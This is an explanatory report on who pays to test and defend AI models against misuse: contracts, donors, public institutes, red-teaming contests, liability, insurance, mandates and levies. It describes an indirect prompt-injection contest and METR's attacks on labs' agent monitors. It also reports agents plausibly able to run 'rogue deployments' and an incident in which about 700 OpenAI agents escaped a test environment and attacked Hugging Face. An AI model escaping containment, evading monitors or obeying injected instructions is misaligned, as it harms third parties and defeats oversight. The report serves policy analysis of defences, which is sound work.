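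Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely put the factory within the legal limit. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, but 59% actually did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system reduced false passes by 80%, to about 6% of readings. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories where the pool paid them, because their incentives were different there.

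Average pollution from the factories then fell by 28%, mostly because the dirtiest factories, which the regulator was most likely to punish, cleaned up. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015. They were not expensive, adding 21,000 rupees (about $420) to the cost of each audit, plus the cost of the back-checks.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, however often their work is checked. The results also depended on a regulator that acted on bad reports. In the year before the experiment, it had temporarily cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of the factories.

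Random assignment and a central pool would be fairly easy to copy for AI, but back-checks would be harder. Two technicians who measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers, but two equally good red teams may find different jailbreaks, or one may find none. Suppose a diligent team finds a universal jailbreak in a week 60% of the time and a careless team 20% of the time. If one team reports nothing and a second team then finds a jailbreak, the miss only doubles the odds that the first team was careless, because careless teams miss 80% of the time and diligent ones 40%. Five such misses in a row would multiply the odds by 32. Whoever ran the pool would therefore need to follow each team over many assignments, or occasionally give it a model with a planted weakness.

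### Contracts, free access and gifts

Most of the money AI developers pay outside testers probably goes through ordinary contracts. For example, the safety tests of Beam, a model from the American developer Reflection, included Shade, an automated attack tool from the red-teaming company Gray Swan (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

Investors provide part of the funding for outside testing companies while they are young. Irregular, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, announced $80m in venture capital in September 2025. This money can pay for staff and tools until the company has enough contracts to cover them. But investors expect to earn it back, and if a testing company's customers are mainly AI developers, it will eventually depend for revenue on the companies it tests.

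Some testers refuse money from AI developers but accept free use of the developers' models. METR, an American non-profit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It takes no payment from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning that developers let it run their models without charge.

This help matters because a test's result depends on how much computing the tester can afford. The AI Security Institute warned in July that low-budget tests may understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The median cost of the runs in which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's simulated network was $168. If the testers had stopped every run at $100, at least half of those runs would have failed and the model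 would have looked much less dangerous. A developer can therefore affect the findings by limiting a tester's free use, even if it doesn't ask to see the report.

Microsoft has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents through its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), according to its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Some laboratories study how people can attack or abuse AI systems, and others study how AI can help defenders. The gifts do not entitle Microsoft to a favourable result or to any test of its own models. A laboratory that hopes for a second gift may still hesitate to embarrass Microsoft, which does not disclose in the announcement how large the gifts are or whether it will repeat them.

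The other part of EXTRA is closer to contract work. Microsoft is building a network of specialists who will join its red teaming where its staff lack expertise, for example in particular languages or kinds of attack. These specialists may well find flaws that Microsoft's employees would miss. But Microsoft decides what they work on, so their findings are more useful for fixing flaws than as independent evidence.

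### Donors

FAR.AI, whose leaderboard showed how much developers' safeguards differ, received funding commitments of more than $30m in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. The main donors were the foundations Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum supports.

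Some developers' money may therefore reach FAR.AI through the Forum, and FAR.AI ranks models from three of the Forum's members. This conflict of interest is milder than under a contract with a developer, because no single developer controls the fund and FAR.AI has four other main donors. Google's model also came third of four on the leaderboard, so Forum membership did not get it a good result.

METR has raised even more, with commitments of around $71m in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the AI Security Institute, and it earns a small amount from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. Its rules on donations used to be looser. In an earlier post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder said that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as these made up less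 than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers. The same post explained that a tester needs so much money because rapidly rising pay at AI companies makes it hard to hire good researchers.

Donors do not always make defence against misuse a priority. In 2024 The Audacious Project, a joint funding initiative, supported both METR and the research institute RAND. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), RAND's work on AI systems concentrated on misuse, while METR's part was to test whether those systems could act autonomously. Much of the $71m will also pay for research on loss of control, so not all of it is money for defence against fraudsters or weapons makers.

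Donors also cannot buy access to a model that its developer has not released. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies told it how they used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Any of the four could refuse next time. METR still published the unwelcome conclusion that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge.

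Such access also makes the tester a target, so it has to spend part of its budget on its own security. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to run public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

### Two public institutes

Governments can pay for tests out of taxes. The British AI Security Institute has a budget of £66m a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has tested over 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT, its parent department.

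The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10m a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which calls it "tiny". If each employee cost $200,000 a year (an invented figure), the budget would pay for 50 people and no computing. METR's donors committed seven times as much in six months, though that money may cover several years of work.

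Most of the leading developers are American, so Britain is paying to test other countries' products. Everyone who uses those products benefits, as in Varian's best-shot case.

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its $10m came out of $55m that Congress provided for NIST's work on AI (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). The federal government may spend more in future. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $28m for CAISI, up from $11m by NIST's count, but also proposed cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844m to $729m (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026).

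In June a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20m a year for CAISI until 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought this was too little and proposed an amendment for $100m but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He admitted that nobody could yet say how much money CAISI needed. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to approve the money each year.

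Neither institute can compel a developer to submit a model. The British institute relies on access agreements with the major developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the American institute's job as making voluntary agreements and helping industry develop voluntary standards. In May 2026 the American institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover pre-release testing and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for such tests but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

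A developer that dislikes an institute's findings could therefore stop cooperating, and the institute would have to wait until the model goes on sale to buy access like anyone else. Models that anyone can download are easier to test because the institute doesn't need the developer's permission. CAISI, for example, assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026.

Public money also comes with the government's own interests. CAISI's remit includes resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and helping the United States dominate international standards, which could make it awkward to publish the weaknesses of American models. ABC News reported that by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent director and, according to anonymous sources, was informally reporting to a White House office. The administration also planned to move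 three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics feared that the White House might soften findings to suit the industry, while others hoped that the connection would bring CAISI more influence and money. No one has shown that the White House changed a finding, but readers can't check results that CAISI doesn't publish.

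### A quarter of a million attempts

In a red-teaming contest, testers win prizes by breaking models, so they have the opposite incentive to Gujarat's old auditors. Gray Swan held a contest in late 2025 on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. The agent may then send the user's private data to the attacker or run malicious software.

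In the competition described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently safer.

The British institute and leading AI developers sponsored the contest, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), so they presumably paid for the prizes. CAISI contributed to the method of analysis and was promised data in return, including participants' attack strategies, which it plans to use to improve its own tests.

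The two main rounds covered 37 kinds of harmful behaviour over two weeks. Participants saw the models under scrambled names, in a different order for each person, so nobody could easily target or spare one company's model. Before asking for a verdict, they could try an attack as often as they liked and watch how the agent responded, as a real attacker could.

This arrangement is fairly close to Gujarat's central pool, because several sponsors share the cost and no developer picks the people who attack its model. A pool can also fund tests of models whose developers contribute nothing, and this contest covered several open-weight models, including one from DeepSeek.

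The results are another reason to share the cost. Attacks that beat the most robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A careful developer that pays testers to attack its model therefore also finds weaknesses in its competitors' models.

However, the sponsors had a business reason to pay for this contest. The victim of a prompt injection is usually the developer's own customer, who may stop using the agent, whereas fraud and weapons work mostly harm people who are not its customers. That the sponsors paid for tests of prompt injection is therefore weak evidence that they would pay as much for a contest on fraud or weapons work.

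### The second test

Developers most need a tester's report before a launch, but attackers keep looking for jailbreaks afterwards. Some funding sources cover tests after launch better than others.

| Source of money | Example | Does it pay for testing after launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' contracts | Commercial red teams | If the developer orders it |
| Free access | METR | Yes, as long as the developer allows it |
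| Microsoft's gifts | 18 university laboratories | If a laboratory chooses to |
| Venture capital | Irregular | It pays for staff and tools; customers decide when to test |
| Donations | FAR.AI, METR | Yes, because they pay salaries between launches |
| Government budgets | AI Security Institute, CAISI | Yes, within a yearly budget and with no power to compel access |
| Contest sponsors | Gray Swan's contests | Yes, while they keep sponsoring new rounds |

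METR's work in 2026 shows that a tester whose income doesn't depend on launches can do more than pre-launch evaluations. METR published summaries of its pre-launch evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, as well as four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. It also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and later three weeks attacking OpenAI's, and found new weaknesses in both.

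Gray Swan's contest has also become a regular event. It ran again in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Reflection and other developers have co-sponsored a three-week bounty for prompt injections against agents set up as customers use them. A regular contest can include new models and attacks each time, but its sponsors are free to leave after a bad result.

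An invented example shows why a developer may not choose to pay for regular tests. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and always finds any universal jailbreak. One new jailbreak appears at a random time each year, and misusers do $1m of harm with it every month until a test finds it. If the developer tests only at its yearly launch, the jailbreak lasts six months on average and causes $6m of harm. With monthly tests, it lasts half a month on average and causes $0.5m. The 11 extra tests cost $2.2m and prevent $5.5m of harm, so society benefits from them. But a developer that bears 4% of the harm would save only $220,000, so it would run only the launch test unless somebody else paid for the other 11 or made the developer pay.

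## Making someone pay by law: liability, insurance, mandates and levies

Donors and sponsors can stop paying for defence at any time, but the law can compel payment. Liability makes a company compensate the people it harms, so the company has a reason to prevent harm. Insurance turns that risk into a yearly premium, which insurers can lower for customers with good safeguards. A mandate requires developers to protect and test their models at their own expense. A levy takes money from them for someone else to spend on defence.

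### Phantom withdrawals

In the 1980s and early 1990s, British and American bank customers complained about cash-machine withdrawals they had not made. An American judge ruled that Citibank could not simply claim its systems were infallible, because no customer could disprove that claim. Federal rules then made American banks refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer was cheating.

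When customers complained about missing money, British banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) describes a clerk who issued an extra card for a Hastings woman's account and used it to make 43 withdrawals of £200 each. Her bank did not believe her when she complained, and found the thief only because he confessed.

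False claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, according to Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security*, though British bankers thought that an American refund rule would bring an avalanche of them.

Anderson was puzzled that American banks spent less on security than British ones, although they bore more of the losses. British banks protected customers' PINs with special hardware, while most American banks used only software. He concluded that the British banks had bought the hardware mainly to show in court that they had been careful. American banks had no use for such evidence. In high-risk areas, they fitted their cash machines with cameras that could show who had taken the money.

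In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalls an explanation that the economist Hal Varian offered him in 2000. The law protected British banks from the cost of fraud, so they became careless, and fraud spread. Economists call this moral hazard.

The comparison suggests that spending on security is a poor measure of protection, though it covers only two countries and Anderson was advising customers who were suing British banks. An AI developer that fears lawsuits may likewise pay for long safety reports that impress a judge, whether or not they prevent misuse of its model.

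### Britain's refund rule for payment scams

Britain has since made its banks pay for another kind of fraud. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal persuades someone to send him money, perhaps by posing as the victim's bank. British consumers lost £460m this way in 2023. Under a voluntary code, member banks repaid 68% of what their customers lost, while most firms outside the code repaid 17%. The bank that had given the criminal an account and received the money generally repaid nothing.

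Since October 2024 the UK's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment firms to refund most victims of payment scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Firms can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, and the rule does not cover international payments or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new check on accounts would cost a receiving bank £2m a year and prevent £5m of scams. Before the rule, the bank would have saved nothing by buying it. If victims now get back 88% of their losses and the receiving bank pays half of that, the check saves it £2.2m, so it is just worth buying. The sending banks also save £2.2m, at no cost to them. If the check cost £3m, it would still be worthwhile for the banks together, but the receiving bank would not buy it alone.

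The PSR commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which found that the value of these scams was about 21% lower after the rule than in 2023, a fall of £73m a year. It fell most at the firms that had previously had the most fraud. Firms spent an extra £44m to £56m a year because of the regulator's policies, including £31m to £42m on detecting and preventing fraud. Total refunds did not change, because firms repaid a larger share of a smaller loss.

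The rule therefore produced a yearly budget for defence without anyone having to ask for donations. Firms told Frontier Economics that they would have to keep investing as scammers changed their methods.

Refunds do not seem to have made customers careless. In the first 18 months, firms repaid £316m, or 88% of qualifying losses, and rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, according to PSR (2026). One reason may be that only 24% of consumers knew about the policy.

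These numbers are an uncertain measure of how much the rule reduced fraud. The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected firms for comparison. Some scammers also switched to payments that the rule does not cover. If the rule caused the whole increase in international scams, it added £39m a year in losses. Allowing for this, and for an estimated £18m reduction in long-running scams that victims had not yet reported, the yearly result is between a net cost of £4m and a net benefit of £8m. Frontier Economics thought the true figure was probably positive, because fraud would have grown without the rule.

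British banks had seen something similar when they began to require PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in online and telephone sales rose sharply, according to *Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2012).

The PSR also tried publicity. From October 2023 it published how much fraud the largest banking groups had and how much they refunded. Banks used the figures to compare themselves with each other, but Frontier Economics found little evidence that publication changed how banks fought fraud or how customers chose a bank.

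Neither policy charges the social networks and telephone companies that many scammers use to reach their victims, or the developers whose models may write the messages. In July 2026 the PSR said technology and telecoms firms must play their part, and promised to publish data on which platforms scammers use.

### Proving that a model caused the harm

A refund rule is fairly easy to apply to banks because every payment has a sending account and a receiving account. Someone who loses money to an AI-written scam usually has only the message as evidence of which AI wrote it.

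To win an ordinary negligence claim, the victim would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. The victim would first have to find out which model the fraudster used, which might require the police to seize the fraudster's computer, and then show that reasonable safeguards would have stopped the fraud. The developer could reply that the fraudster would have used another model or written the message himself.

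The developer could also argue that the fraudster's crime was a "superseding cause", which would relieve the developer of liability. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that a user's malicious prompt can count as such a cause. But American courts generally reject this argument if the user's act was part of the risk that the developer created. A developer that releases a model knowing that people can easily jailbreak it may therefore still share liability.

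Courts also ask whether the harm was foreseeable. A developer can foresee that somebody will use its model for fraud, but not which words the model will write or which steps an AI agent will take. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that this general foreseeability may establish that the developer owed some duty of care, but that it does not settle how to divide the blame between developer and user.

A victim might not have to prove carelessness if they claim that the model was a defective product. American courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product, so it is unclear whether they would allow such a claim, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

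Even if victims rarely win in court, liability could increase spending on defence. In the earlier example, where misuse caused $100m of harm a year without defence, a payer that bore 4% of the harm spent $1m, which left $50m of harm. Suppose the victims of a tenth of the harm can identify the model, and half of them win full compensation. The developer then bears another 5%, for a total of 9%. By the same formula, it does best to spend $2m, which reduces the harm to about $33m. The public is much better off, although most victims still get nothing and the harm is more than three times the $10m that would remain at the best level of spending.

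Liability can also discourage developers from looking for dangers, because a victim's lawyer could use their test results to show that they knew. The public relies heavily on developers to find these dangers. For frontier AI, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability after the event, on its own, "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and wants officials or neutral experts to check developers' work beforehand.

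US policymakers may rule out developer liability for misuse before the courts have settled the question. In March 2026 the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*).

### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face in July. About 700 of OpenAI's own agents got out of a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days, without anyone misusing them.

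The case avoids the most difficult steps in a misuse claim because the attack is known to have come from OpenAI's models, and no criminal user stands between the developer and the victim. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, with their safeguards removed, in an environment it did not monitor properly.

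California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it tested its models, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The state also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, a claim more familiar from pollution cases. If the court accepts this, a state could act against a developer that endangers the public without waiting for each victim to prove a loss. California makes the externality argument in its complaint, saying that governments, businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

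OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had strengthened its safeguards since the incident and published detailed reports on it.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, repayment of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The penalties depend on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents once each, the penalties would be $400,000, which would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions, but they would be $5bn if it counted a million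 misled customers instead.

None of this money would automatically pay for better defences. The court order California wants could matter more, because it would require OpenAI to change how it operates.

A victory for California would not show that a developer is liable when a customer misuses its model. Florida's suit against OpenAI addresses that question more directly. It cites ChatGPT conversations connected to a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims*. But the suit also covers self-harm, addiction and children's data, so its outcome may not clearly settle the question of misuse either.

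### What insurers could reward

A developer that may have to pay damages can insure against them, and its insurer then loses money if the developer's safeguards fail. Suppose an insurer expects to pay out $10m a year on a developer's behalf and charges $12m. If an independent red team finds that the safeguards are strong, the insurer may expect to pay only $6m and charge $7.2m. The developer would save $4.8m a year, so it could afford regular tests. An insurer with many customers can also see which safeguards go with fewer claims and tell all of them.

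Insurers can only reward safeguards against harm that someone would have to pay for. If the law does not hold developers liable for fraud that their users commit, better defences against fraud will not lower the developers' premiums.

Cyber insurance has other problems that would affect AI too. In 2006 Anderson and Moore described the market as underdeveloped, partly because one flaw in a widely used program can harm many customers at once. They thought even Microsoft would be unlikely to find an insurer if the law made software makers pay for all such losses.

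Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1m in a given year. It expects to pay out $10m. If the losses are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than $20m, so it needs about $20m in reserve. If investors want 8% a year on that reserve, the insurer has to charge each company about $11,600.

Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and one universal jailbreak would hit them all. The expected payout is still $10m, but there is a 1% chance that the insurer will have to pay $1bn. It needs $1bn in reserve, which costs $80m a year, so it has to charge each company $90,000 to cover an expected loss of $10,000. Few companies would buy that policy, however good its discounts for safeguards.

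Insurers also lack data. If each AI developer has a serious incident once every 100 years on average, an insurer that covers ten developers for five years has a 60% chance of seeing none. The insurer could not tell whether better safeguards had halved the risk, and the models would have changed several times during those five years.

Laws that make companies disclose breaches helped cyber insurers. Anderson notes that a company that loses data on five million customers may have to write to all of them, which costs enough to interest insurers. Laws that require developers to report AI incidents could similarly help insurers by giving them a record of incidents to count.

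For now, many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. In January 2026 the American insurance-data company Verisk introduced standard clauses that insurers can use to exclude generative AI from business liability policies. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a much broader exclusion for several kinds of policy.

Others sell specialised cover. In 2025, Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when a company's AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. The startup AIUC audits AI agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. These policies mainly protect businesses from the mistakes of AI systems they use. They may well fund regular testing of a shop's chatbot or a bank's agent, but a stranger defrauded by someone using a jailbroken model is not the policyholder and may have no claim.

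### What the new laws require

Lawmakers can impose a mandate without relying on victims or insurers to measure the harm. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that shows them how to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act still applies to developers that do not sign.

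The code's safety chapter covers risks such as help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers that sign it promise safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and other attempts to get around them. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment or they cannot find anyone qualified. After release they must give outside evaluators free access to the model, so testers such as METR would not have to depend on a developer's goodwill. From August 2026 the Commission can fine developers under the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

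California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on public disclosure. Companies with revenue above $500m that develop the largest models must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far they used outside evaluators, though the law does not require them to use any. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum penalty is $1m per violation.

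New York's RAISE Act, as agreed with the governor in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It sets penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and up to $3m for later ones, and is due to take effect in January 2027. Legislators first passed a version that banned releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but dropped the ban in the agreement with the governor.

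Whether a penalty changes a developer's decision depends on its size. In the earlier example, a stricter filter would have cost a developer $12m in sales and saved it $4m in harm, leaving it $8m worse off. With a $1m penalty, the developer would still keep the weaker filter. For a developer with a turnover of $10bn, the maximum European fine is $300m, so even a 5% chance of paying it adds $15m to the expected cost of keeping the weaker filter, which is more than the $8m saved.

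Publicity alone did little to change how British banks fought fraud. SB 53 may achieve more because it holds developers to the plans they publish, but this also gives them a reason to promise as little as possible. A mandate can also help victims in court. According to Lawfare, American courts often treat a breach of a safety law, or of an industry's own standards, as strong evidence of negligence. A victim who could show that a developer had ignored its published plan would then have less to prove.

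Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November 2026. He wants compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators stationed inside AI companies, and government power to block dangerous training. He also suggests waiting perhaps two to three months before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

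Sacks's objection has some force, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for large and small companies. If compliance costs $20m a year, a developer with revenue of $20bn spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while one with $100m spends 20% and may have to close. Legislators can exempt small developers from the main duties, as California and New York do, but misusers can then switch to an exempt developer's model if it is capable enough. Public funding for small developers' tests would reduce their costs without exempting them.

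### Fees for drug reviews and a levy on banks

A levy could provide that money. The United States has charged drug companies for product reviews since 1992. In fiscal 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged about $4.7m for an application with clinical data, whether or not it approved the drug. Companies also pay a yearly fee for each approved product. Together the fees bring in well over $1bn a year, more than Congress provides for the same work.

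Congress renews the FDA's user-fee programme every five years, after the agency has negotiated with the industry over what the fees will pay for and how quickly the agency will review applications. The FDA then calculates each year's fees from a formula in the law. A company that dislikes a decision can't withhold its fees, but the industry can bargain for faster reviews at each renewal, and the FDA would have to dismiss many of its reviewers if the programme lapsed.

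The early agreements also left a gap that would be familiar to AI testers. For the first ten years, the FDA could not spend the fees on checking the safety of drugs already on sale. The companies wanted quick approvals, so they paid only for work before launch. Congress later allowed spending on safety after approval. Since fiscal 2018, about 80% of the fee money has come from yearly fees rather than application fees, so it depends less on how many new drugs companies submit.

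The companies that pay Britain's economic crime levy have less say over it. Parliament approves the rates, and the companies do not negotiate performance targets in return. Since 2022, banks, accountants, estate agents and other businesses that must guard against money laundering have paid a fixed yearly sum if their British revenue exceeds £10.2m. At first a medium-sized firm paid £10,000 and the largest paid £250,000, but the government doubled the charge for the largest firms in 2024. The government set out to raise about £100m a year to fight money laundering.

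A similar levy could pay for AI testing. A 0.1% levy on developers with combined revenue of $100bn (an invented figure) would raise $100m a year, more than the British AI Security Institute's budget and ten times that of its American counterpart. An independent body could then pay testers and assign them to models, much as Gujarat's central pool did with auditors, and could test each model throughout the year instead of only at launch.

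New York has come closest to doing this. The RAISE Act creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for their own supervision. The act apparently lets the department charge large AI developers for the office's costs in the same way. However, the money would pay for supervision, and the act does not require the office to test models.

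### Steady money and the weakest developer

The table shows whether each of the four routes can pay for defence every year and whether it reaches the developer with the poorest safeguards.

| Route | How steady is the money? | Does it reach the weakest developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Damages are unpredictable, but a clear rule can lead to yearly spending on prevention, as with British banks | Only if victims can identify its model and it has enough money to pay them |
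| Insurance | Premiums arrive yearly, but insurers can withdraw cover | Only if it chooses to buy insurance or the law makes it |
| Mandates | Developers have to pay as long as the government enforces the rules | Only if it is large enough for the law to cover and within the government's reach |
| Levies | Income is fairly predictable until legislators change the law | The money can pay for tests of its model, but cannot make it repair the model |

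Liability does least to deter developers with few assets. A company that owns only $10m will treat that as the most it can lose, even if its model could cause $1bn of harm. Governments deal with the same problem among drivers by making them buy insurance, and could do the same for developers. But a small developer's premium would have to cover possible harm far greater than its assets, so compulsory insurance might put it out of business, just as an expensive mandate would.

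A foreign developer with no office or customers in a country may ignore its courts and regulators, yet the developer's downloadable models can still cause harm there. Governments can more easily reach the cloud companies whose computers many people rent to run such models. They could require these companies to check accounts and monitor use, paid for out of the rental price, but this would not affect people who run the models on their own machines.
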